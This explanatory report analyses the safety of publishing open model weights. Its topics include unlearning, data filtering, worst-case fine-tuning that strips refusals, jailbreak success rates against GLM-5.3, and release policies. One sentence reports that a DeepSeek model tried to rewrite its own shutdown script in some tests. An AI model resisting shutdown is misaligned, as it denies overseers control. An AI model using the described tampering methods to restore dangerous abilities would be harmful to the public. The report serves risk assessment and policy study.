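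In one test, researchers trained a model to refuse geography questions, and it refused all 159 of them. A weaker model then suggested possible answers, and the trained model judged each one. When the right answer was among the suggestions, the trained model picked it 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the original model. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems, because the trained model was right on only 84% of all 159 questions, and taking the weaker model's most common suggestion would have been right on 85%.

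The Perl experiments are more convincing, because Proud and Fram ran the programs to see if they worked. Editing a single layer removed about half of the model's ability to write working Perl and did little damage to its ability in two other programming languages. They did this five times, and each time eight training examples restored at least half of the lost ability. Editing all 36 layers was harder to control. In one run, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 45% to 11% within six training steps, and in other runs the model got worse at another language first.

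They also found that very small changes to a model's weights can vanish when a developer rounds the weights to the lower precision that released models typically use. An unlearning method, or an attack on it, may therefore look stronger in the laboratory than it is in the released model. They conclude that unlearning "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today".

### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

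Filtering removes dangerous material before pretraining, so the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, which was 8% to 9% of documents. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the harmless ones in the last stage of pretraining. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

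O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with a public set of multiple-choice questions about background knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The original set was a poor test because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped items that other models could guess without seeing the question. They also used a harder format in which the model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their general abilities showed no decline.

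The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subjects, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid the added defences, but it didn't restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models because the articles didn't contain it.

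The attack was large by the standards of earlier tests, but it used only about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for one such run costs about $50. They treat 10,000 steps as enough to restore what filtering removed, while O'Brien and colleagues present it as the amount the models withstood. The difference matters less than it seems, because someone who can run 10,000 steps can run more, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand extra would add very little to the cost.

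Their case for filtering rests more on how hard the data is to get. The original questions and training documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and an attacker might find dangerous material harder to collect than these harmless substitutes. It is unknown how good the attacker's data would have to be. If a few hundred well-chosen documents were enough, collecting them would be much less of an obstacle.

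### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information that an attacker puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts and asked them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles the model's processing of harmful subjects, to filtering prevented this. But no combination of defences they tested resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text.

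An attacker who has already found the right document could read it without a model, as O'Brien and colleagues note about search tools. This limits what the attacker gains by supplying the text to a model, though the model would still help by explaining the document or combining it with others. Filtering therefore gives more protection when the knowledge is hard to find than when a search engine would turn it up.

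Filtering also doesn't suit every kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Specialised facts appear in a small part of the training data, but abusive language doesn't depend on rare facts. In other studies, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to jailbreak.

A mild filter may also achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biological material in gpt-oss's training data and screened out hazardous text. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability without the same reduction, and found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as its general ability would predict.

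### Filtering more finely, and training in reverse

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) try to make filtering more durable by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing this filtering took 13 times as many tokens of medical text as undoing a standard unlearning method.

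In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combine document filtering with active suppression. Training normally adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word of a text. On every fiftieth step, they add an adjustment that makes the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents that the filter removed. They then count how many tokens of medical papers an attacker must train the model on before it predicts such papers as well as an unfiltered model does.

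| Parameters | Document filtering | Word-level filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

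Suppression tripled the number of tokens needed on the smallest model and increased it 20-fold on the largest. General abilities declined only slightly, though knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine, declined more. The larger effect on larger models is promising because the models that matter most are far larger than these.

In absolute terms, however, undoing suppression takes little compute, even on the largest model. It requires about 13 quadrillion operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A graphics card of the kind that Maiwald and colleagues priced could do that in under a minute.

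Filtering alone failed here after 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, while O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 305 million. The two studies measured recovery differently. A model can probably learn to predict medical prose by picking up its vocabulary and style, long before it learns enough facts to answer difficult questions. The models, subjects and filters also differed, so the gap can't show which filter was better, but it does show that "resistance to fine-tuning" means little without a definition of recovery.

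Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins but barely affected their predictions for others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored the ability. This cost more for larger models, but the computing cost at most $79 even for the largest, which had three billion parameters. Viral sequences are available in public databases, so the cost of data offers little protection here, although O'Brien and colleagues count on it.

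### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can't know which of these obstacles an attacker will overcome, but it can try to overcome them itself and measure what the resulting model can do. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI published it in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing, who could retrain the model extensively but not build a similar one from scratch.

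The researchers first removed the model's refusals, then trained it to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and hacking. For biology, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and gave it a web browser and a mixture of public, private and newly made data. For hacking, the model practised on 264 competition puzzles with a browser and a command line.

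The retrained gpt-oss was compared with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. On tests run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. In hacking, retraining made little difference, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3.

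Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but wouldn't substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They had not retrained the rival open models in the same way, so the comparison understated what an attacker could do with those models, and the true difference may have been smaller than the one they measured.

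Other limitations could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. OpenAI's researchers didn't try restoring the biological documents that the company had filtered out of the training data, and they say that more pretraining of this kind might have made the attack more effective. Their hacking dataset was small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The test also shows only the best result that one team achieved, and another team might do better. OpenAI was judging its own product, although SecureBio and other outside groups took part or commented.

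Other developers have adopted the method. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab ran a fine-tuning study to bring out the worst-case abilities of its open-weight model Inkling before releasing it in July 2026. The lab also ran its own safety tests, and four outside organisations tested the model. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It considers such a finding important but not sufficient, because a model that is no more capable than its rivals could still be easier to customise for harm.

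### Two kinds of zero

The OpenAI study shows why limits on a model's abilities protect against retraining in a way that refusal doesn't. The released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored above the human expert baseline of 20%. In realistic simulations of computer networks, gpt-oss also scored zero unless it received hints, but retraining didn't help. The model hadn't been refusing these tasks, so there was no hidden ability to uncover.

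Proud and Fram express the requirement for a safeguard on published weights as an inequality. In simplified form it is

max M(a(θ)) ≤ τ, over every attack a that costs no more than B

θ is the published weights, a(θ) is the weights after an attack, and M is performance on the dangerous task, measured in whichever question format gives the highest score. The safeguard works if the strongest attack within the budget B leaves M at or below the threshold τ and the model keeps nearly all of its useful abilities. Refusal lowers M only for the unmodified weights, so it fails this test once B covers a short fine-tuning run. A low ceiling on the model's dangerous capability keeps M below τ for every attack within the budget.

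The attacker's assumed budget must be limited, since someone with enough money could train a new model from scratch. Filtering and suppression are meant to raise the cost of crossing τ, and so far they have raised it by large factors from a very low starting point. A model that is too weak for the dangerous task offers the most dependable protection, because an attacker would have to add abilities that its developer never managed to create. Such a model will usually also be weaker at legitimate work in the same field.

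Even a correct upper limit on what attackers can do with a model can rise after its weights are published. The weights stay the same, but attackers gain better search tools, better training data and newer models that can produce that data. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts may deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, but not someone searching published source code for flaws. Each attempt also becomes cheaper as the price of computing falls.

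## What follows for decisions to publish model weights?

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to allow for attackers who will retrain the model and whose tools will keep improving after the release. The evidence so far suggests an argument about how to decide:

1. Publishing the weights removes every access-dependent protection.
2. People who hold the weights can remove the model's refusals.
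3. The developer can't take the weights back.
4. The developer should therefore judge the model by what it can do without any safeguards.

The three premises are mostly true, but each needs some qualification, and this affects what the developer should measure.

### How far the premises hold

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It noted that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those resist jailbreaks. Tests of a DeepSeek model by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, give some idea of how much a provider's filters help. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. The tests measured misbehaviour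 by the model, not misuse by a person, but a downloaded copy lacks the filters in either case.

Some obstacles to misuse remain after publication. The largest models need hardware that few people own, so many users will go through a hosting company, which can run classifiers and ban accounts. Others will rent machines from a cloud company, which knows who is paying but usually not what they ask the model. These obstacles hinder casual misusers far more than well-funded groups.

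The tampering tests showed that attackers can remove refusals with few resources, but the weights can hold other protections too. If the developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data, the attacker must find replacement material. An attacker can also add abilities that the released model lacked. A model "without any safeguards" should therefore mean one that has undergone the most effective retraining a realistic attacker could afford.

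Retraining a model to stop it refusing is a stricter test than switching off the provider's external guardrails. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek will remove its external guardrails and retest every model before publishing the weights. A model tested this way may still refuse dangerous requests because of its safety training, and so look safer than it is, as gpt-oss did before OpenAI retrained it.

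The hardest premise to dispute is that publishing model weights is irreversible. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* cites Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator found after its release to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. It was eventually withdrawn, but copies still circulate. For language models, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* points out that nobody can patch copies people have already downloaded, so once someone shares a method for bypassing their safeguards, it keeps working indefinitely.

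A simple calculation shows why irreversibility justifies more testing. Suppose publication brings a benefit B, but with probability q the model proves dangerous and also causes harm H. Publishing at once is worth B − qH on average. If testing costs c and always reveals the danger, testing first is worth (1 − q)B − c, because the developer then publishes only a safe model. Testing first is better when

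q(H − B) > c

If publication has a benefit of B = 100 and a q = 5% chance of causing harm of H = 1,000, testing is worth up to 45, nearly half the benefit of publication. If the developer could limit the harm to 150 by withdrawing the model, testing would be worth only 2.5. Real tests miss things, which lowers their value, but they are still worth more when the model can't be withdrawn.

The danger from releasing a model's weights may fade over time, even though the release can't be undone. A model that finds flaws in today's software becomes less useful to attackers as people fix those flaws. Biological defences may take years to develop, so a model that helps with biological attacks could stay dangerous for much longer.

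### Does capability lead to harm?

A model's dangerous abilities cause harm only when someone uses them. Transformer wrote that it had seen few concrete examples of people using DeepSeek's models to cause serious harm, despite reports of some cyberattacks. It also said that v3.2, the model under discussion, probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous.

A record of little harm is therefore weak evidence about how much harm more capable models would do. The record is also incomplete, because no company can monitor how people use downloaded copies. Much of what is known about the misuse of hosted models comes from providers examining their customers' conversations.

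刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek thinks risk depends on a model's tendencies, the resources it can use and the setting in which people deploy it, as well as on its capability. For example, a model may be able to deceive people but have no tendency to do so. Distinguishing capability from tendency helps in judging whether a model might act against its user's wishes. It helps less with deliberate misuse, because a malicious user supplies the intention and can retrain the model's tendencies.

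Misuse still takes resources beyond the model itself. A biological attack requires materials and laboratory skill, while a cyberattack may require little more than a computer and a target with an unpatched flaw. The same amount of help from a model could therefore lead to harm sooner in hacking than in biology, even if the worst biological outcome would be far more serious.

Test scores can also give a misleading idea of what a model can do. ExploitBench tests how well models turn software flaws into working attacks, and gives partial credit for reaching milestones along the way. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to CAISI. But it did not execute arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, on any of the 41 tasks, as DeepLearning.AI reports in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, executed arbitrary code on an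 average of 20 tasks. For a decision about publication, the number of completed attacks may be more informative than the overall score.

A capability test shows roughly how much a model could contribute to harm, but it doesn't predict how much harm people will do with it. A developer who relies on these tests alone will sometimes withhold a model whose release would have done little damage. This caution is easier to justify for a possible pandemic than for a possible wave of fraudulent emails.

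### Measuring the added harm

Even a dangerous model adds little harm if attackers already have something just as good. The usual term is marginal risk, which means the difference between the harm to expect if the developer publishes and the harm to expect if it doesn't:

marginal risk = expected harm with publication − expected harm without it

The second term includes harm that people could do with existing open models, jailbroken closed models, search engines and human experts. It also includes harm from models that other developers will publish later, so the answer depends on the date.

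Suppose a model can complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks once someone has removed its safeguards. On 1 January, the best open-weight model can complete 30. A rival that completes 50 appears on 1 April, and another that completes 65 appears on 1 August. Assume that a stronger model can do everything a weaker one can. The last column of the table adds up how much sooner each task would become possible if the model were published, so one task made possible three months sooner counts as three task-months.

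| Publication date | Tasks already possible with open models | Tasks added at once | Task-months added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 30 | 30 | 130 |
| 1 April | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 1 June | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 August | 65 | 0 | 0 |

The model is the same in every row. Publishing it in January adds 30 tasks for three months and 10 tasks for the next four, while publishing it in August adds none by this measure.

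Attackers' access to closed models can also reduce the risk that publication adds. If attackers could already complete 45 of the tasks with a jailbroken closed model, publication in January would add only 85 task-months. But a closed model's provider can detect and ban some misusers, so the model is rarely as useful to them as a copy of their own. Counting a closed model's full ability as already available would therefore understate the risk of publication.

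Open-weight models have been improving quickly. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on narrow hacking tasks and one from November 2025 on longer exercises. This put open models four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warns that the shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder.

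Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 within weeks, and in August Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench for its next model, GLM-5.3. A model that scored 40% would have set a record for open weights in July but been well below the record a month later. Z.ai and CAISI tested the models separately, so the scores may not be strictly comparable. A developer that finishes its assessment in July and publishes in September should repeat the comparison, because it may by then favour publication.

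Marginal risk has a serious weakness as a rule for a whole industry. If five developers in turn each publish a model that completes five more tasks than the last, each can say it added little, but together they raise the total from 30 to 55. Each release also makes the next one look safer. The calculation in the table also ignores the possibility that a published model may help rivals build their own sooner.

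DeepSeek's policy partly addresses this problem. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that the company will record each model's marginal and cumulative contributions to a risk. But recording the total doesn't limit it. To do that, a developer would have to set an absolute level of danger above which it won't publish, whatever its rivals have done.

There is a case against keeping an absolute limit after others have crossed it, because a developer that withholds a model no better than one a rival has already published gives up the benefits of publishing without preventing much harm. The limit matters most for the first developer to reach it, which can't argue that a comparable model is already available.

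### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai's launch of GLM-5.3 turned these questions into a public dispute. Z.ai intended to let anyone download the model, while Anthropic allows only vetted organisations to use its Mythos 5. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 slightly outperformed Mythos 5 at finding and confirming software flaws, scoring 84.5% against 83.8% on the CyberGym test. It did worse at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen. In a separate timed test of building attacks, Mythos 5 finished 181 tasks within two hours and 247 within six, while GLM-5.3 finished 105 and 130.

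As a precaution, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, as described in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A Concordia AI researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for such a delay. Z.ai also said that it had added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks, though only the training affects the weights.

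OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open-weight models that hack nearly as well as the leading models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published in late September by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports Anthropic's own tests. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same attacks never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's release significantly increases the capabilities available to malicious hackers, but acknowledged that defenders can benefit too.

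The comparison with Claude is a fair measure of what an attacker can get from each product. It doesn't show whether Z.ai's safety training was worse than Anthropic's, because the Claude models had their safeguards on, and Anthropic's strongest protections against hacking are classifiers that it runs outside the model. Comparing the training would require testing Claude without those classifiers. Even if GLM-5.3 had resisted every jailbreak, an attacker could still have retrained it, so a better score would have done little to make publishing its weights safe.

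Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since free models compete with its products. According to Fortune (2026), the technology investor David Sacks accuses its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "regulatory capture". The accusation is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open models. This is a reason to check Anthropic's evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence is wrong. On 17 September, CAISI had already described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, which provides an outside check on the narrower question of capability.

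Both companies can cite large benefits for defenders. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai and its partners used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including more than 1,000 that posed a medium or high risk. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders with access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, found over 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

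In both cases, though, the defenders worked with the developer, so neither figure shows that the public needed the weights. The Anthropic figure shows how much defenders can do without them. The case for publishing GLM-5.3 depends more on the defenders whom no company would have invited to work with it.

### What openness makes possible

One such defender was Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting on the debate. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and it used an open model to analyse the attack because questions about the incident triggered closed models' security filters. A defender investigating an attack has to discuss how it worked, and a classifier may not be able to tell that discussion from planning another attack. Vetted access helps only if the provider has approved the defender before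 the emergency.

Safety research also depends on open weights. Outside researchers can't run gradient attacks, edit a model's internal activity or test methods of tampering unless they have the weights. Much of the evidence about how easily safety training can be removed exists because companies such as Meta and Alibaba published their models' weights. A closed developer can give outside researchers similar access, but it then chooses who examines its product and may limit what they publish.

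Older or smaller open models are enough for only some of this research, because results from a model with eight billion parameters may not hold for one a hundred times larger. If every highly capable model stayed closed, outside researchers would know less about the most important systems than about weaker ones.

Privacy is a simpler benefit of publishing weights. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' records to an AI company or accept that company's rules on keeping data. Running the model this way typically costs less too. People can also adapt the model to a language or trade that large providers neglect, and keep using it after a provider would have retired it.

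Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good. If a few companies control the only capable models, they decide who may use them, for what purposes and at what price, and who counts as a trustworthy defender. Publishing old models does little to address this concern if the power comes from having the newest ones.

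Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models. He also has a commercial interest, because Nvidia sells the chips that run them. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) attributes the campaign to surprise at Kimi K3, which came close to the performance of leading American models. Among the companies that did not sign, Willison (2026) singled out Anthropic, which published a reply three days later.

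Supporters of open models often compare them with open-source software such as Linux, which a large community inspects and repairs. The comparison works for flaws that hurt the user, such as vulnerability to prompt injection, because users have a reason to install a corrected version. It works badly for misuse, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack has no reason to install an update that makes the model refuse.

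These benefits don't all require the same degree of openness. A hospital may need the weights but not a model that can attack computer networks, while a security team may need a model with that ability but be willing to use it through a provider. Developers can try to serve each group separately, although that won't satisfy people who object to developers having so much control.

### Between closed and open

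In a staged release, a developer starts with limited access and widens it as evidence accumulates. Thinking Machines Lab suggests monitored access through a provider, hosted fine-tuning and vetting of defenders as possible stages. The developer can reverse any of these stages but can't take back published weights, so it should demand the strongest evidence before publishing them.

During a monitored stage, a developer can see what people try to do with the model and which jailbreaks they find. The developer can't learn from this what people would do with an unmonitored copy, since those with the worst intentions have good reason to wait for one. Hosted fine-tuning gives a closer approximation because customers can change the model's behaviour, but the provider still sees their training data. A developer therefore still needs to run its own worst-case tests, even after months of hosting without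 a serious incident.

Delaying publication helps only if defenders use the time to prepare. Suppose a model can find 1,000 flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access can repair 200 of them a month. If the developer publishes the weights after two months, 600 flaws remain for attackers to find, and after five months none remain. Without early access, defenders would still have all 1,000 to repair on the day of publication, except any they had found and repaired by other means. Repairs also take time to reach users, so a developer should measure progress by how many systems have installed them.

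The release of GLM-5.3 combined a delay with early access, which is sensible, but the delay was short. Axios reported the launch on 14 August, and CAISI was assessing GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model by 17 September, so the delay lasted less than five weeks. Some organisations take longer than that to install an ordinary security update.

Limiting access to vetted users and never publishing the weights gives defenders the most time. It also leaves the developer permanently in charge of who gets access, and excludes people who lack an employer or the right documents. Anthropic used this approach for Mythos Preview, but less than six months later Fasano and colleagues described GLM-5.3 as having similarly strong abilities. The protection from restricting Mythos Preview therefore lasted only until another company published a comparable model.

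Another option is to publish a model without its most dangerous abilities. Developers can filter the training data, which seems to work best for removing specialised knowledge, or leave out training they would otherwise add. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise hacking tasks, so the company could have published a version without that practice. That version would still have programmed well, and finding flaws requires many of the same skills as fixing them.

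Thinking Machines Lab calls separating dangerous capabilities from general intelligence an open research question. If this becomes possible, developers could offer the full model to vetted users and publish a version without the dangerous capabilities. They would then need to show that an attacker can't easily restore those capabilities, perhaps by training the published model on the full model's answers.

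### How three developers decide

DeepSeek, Thinking Machines Lab and Anthropic set out positions on open weights in the second half of 2026. DeepSeek's, published in December, has the most detailed rules. The company treats hosting and publication as separate decisions, so a model approved for its website doesn't automatically qualify for download. It ranks each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, because a model that is mediocre overall could be the most dangerous in one of these areas.

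| Tier | Position in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, safety measures, tests without guardrails and approval by the ethics committee; the company also considers a staged release |
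| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that documents a safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek won't accept, and the safety margin is the distance between that level and the risk that remains after its safety measures. 程 reports that for L2 models, DeepSeek will prioritize measures that keep working after the weights are published. This is the right priority, because most of the measures that protect its hosted models stop working after publication.

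The lowest tier depends entirely on marginal risk, and its upper limit rises whenever a rival publishes a stronger model. After GLM-5.3, a DeepSeek model could be much better at hacking than any open model of the previous year and still fall into L1, where it wouldn't need a red-line analysis. The strictest tier may rarely apply, because open models have generally trailed the best closed models by several months. Most of the difficult decisions are therefore likely to fall in L2.

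ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins. Outsiders may learn that a model passed without learning how close it came to failing. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, the model and product teams, and safety and legal staff, and it can invite outside experts. Some of the people who approve a release may therefore have helped build the model or stand to gain from its success, although the policy keeps the evaluation and release teams separate. 刘 doubts whether companies will reliably keep such self-imposed commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

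Thinking Machines Lab asks whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. Readiness includes organisations' ability to repair their systems early and catch attacks in progress. The company's rule is to "choose the most open option the evidence supports", and it allows for publishing a model later if defences improve. Unlike a comparison with rival models, this approach accounts for the fact that better defences reduce the harm from every model at once. But the company gives no measure of readiness, and it isn't clear who could judge whether hospitals or water companies in a hundred countries are prepared.

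The lab's own model, Inkling, was not among the most capable, and the lab relied mainly on the simpler comparison with existing open models. Outside testers examined hacking and weapons knowledge, general misuse, treatment of vulnerable users, and signs that the model might scheme or sabotage its task. This method suits a model that is less capable than the leading models, but it leaves the harder question of what to do with a more capable one for a later release.

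In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei denies that the company has ever advocated a ban on open-weight models and describes those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. Amodei argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't prevent attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Instead, Amodei calls for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

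Amodei agrees with the industry letter that open weights strengthen some competition and give customers more control, but disputes its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei's example is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

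That asymmetry is plausible for biology but less obvious for software, where the same model can find a flaw and help repair it. Amodei would settle such questions by testing models before release. Laboratory tests can measure what a model enables an attacker to do, but they reveal much less about how quickly thousands of organisations will respond, and they don't determine how much risk is acceptable. The statement doesn't specify what test result should block publication, so a developer could support mandatory testing and still disagree with Anthropic about almost every release.

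A common test for open and closed models would also need to measure each as an attacker would find it, with a hosted model's classifiers on and an open model without any. The same pass mark would then be fair. Testing both without safeguards would be too harsh on the hosted model if nobody could steal its weights.

### Stolen weights

Whoever steals a closed model's weights gets the same access as if the developer had published them. The developer gets no chance to stage the release, warn defenders or leave out dangerous abilities. Defenders don't receive a copy, and they may not know the attacker has one. A theft by one government might lead to fewer crimes than publication would, since fewer people could use the model, but it would also bring fewer benefits.

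Stealing a model's weights can carry a higher marginal risk than publishing weights typically does, because the most capable models are closed. If open models are four to seven months behind, someone who steals a leading model gets its capabilities roughly that much sooner. This advantage shrinks as open models catch up, so stealing the weights on the day of release is worse than stealing them a year later.

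METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, follows the same logic in a sample safety framework. It recommends encrypting unreleased weights, limiting unmonitored access to them within the company and guarding against insiders, but only for models at least as capable as an available open-weight one. Guarding a model achieves little if anyone can download a better one. In an earlier version, METR set a minimum of security level 3 on a scale developed by the research organisation RAND, and asked for stronger security for models that pose greater risks. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, but not the most capable governments.

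DeepSeek's policy also covers theft, according to 程. Even a company committed to open weights has reason to guard against it, because a thief could take a model before the company had tested it, or one it had decided not to publish.

Closed developers therefore need to know what their models can do without safeguards, just as open ones do. Suppose publishing a model would cause harm of 1,000 on some scale, and there is a 3% chance each year that a thief will take the weights and cause the same harm. The expected harm from theft is then 30 a year. This may be acceptable, but a company that tests only its guarded product can't make the calculation, because it doesn't know how much harm the unguarded model could cause. The chance of theft is even harder to estimate, since successful thieves have good reason to keep the theft secret.

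A company can copy some of a model's capability without stealing its weights, by training its own model on the other model's answers. Amodei says this method, called distillation, can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. Keeping weights secret therefore delays the spread of a capability less than it would if competitors had to start from scratch.

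### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act doesn't prohibit publishing a model's weights. It exempts many free and open-source models from some of its documentation duties, but not those that pose a "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. Providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack, whether or not they publish the weights.

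The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, is a guide that companies can use to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, though following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories recognise that they should assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously, which is much harder after a model's weights are published. A provider can keep studying the model and warning people about it, but it can't add safeguards to copies already in use, so in practice it has to put its most important safety measures in place before release.

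Businesses that use a downloaded model may have duties of their own. ChinaTechNews suggests that organisations subject to the AI Act may still need to test DeepSeek's models independently before using them for high-risk purposes, partly because the company may not publish its full safety analysis.

In the United States, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 after their developers had launched them, so the assessments didn't serve as permission to release. They do give other developers an official measurement of what open models can already do, which helps them estimate marginal risk. Amodei has called for mandatory testing before release, but acknowledges that it would have to apply worldwide, including in China, to be effective.

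Observers have speculated since January 2025 that the Chinese government would force its companies to keep their models closed. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observed in August that the companies were still releasing open models. DeepSeek's tiers are a company policy, so another Chinese developer could publish an equally strong model under different rules or none. DeepSeek would then include that model in the baseline it uses to judge its next release.
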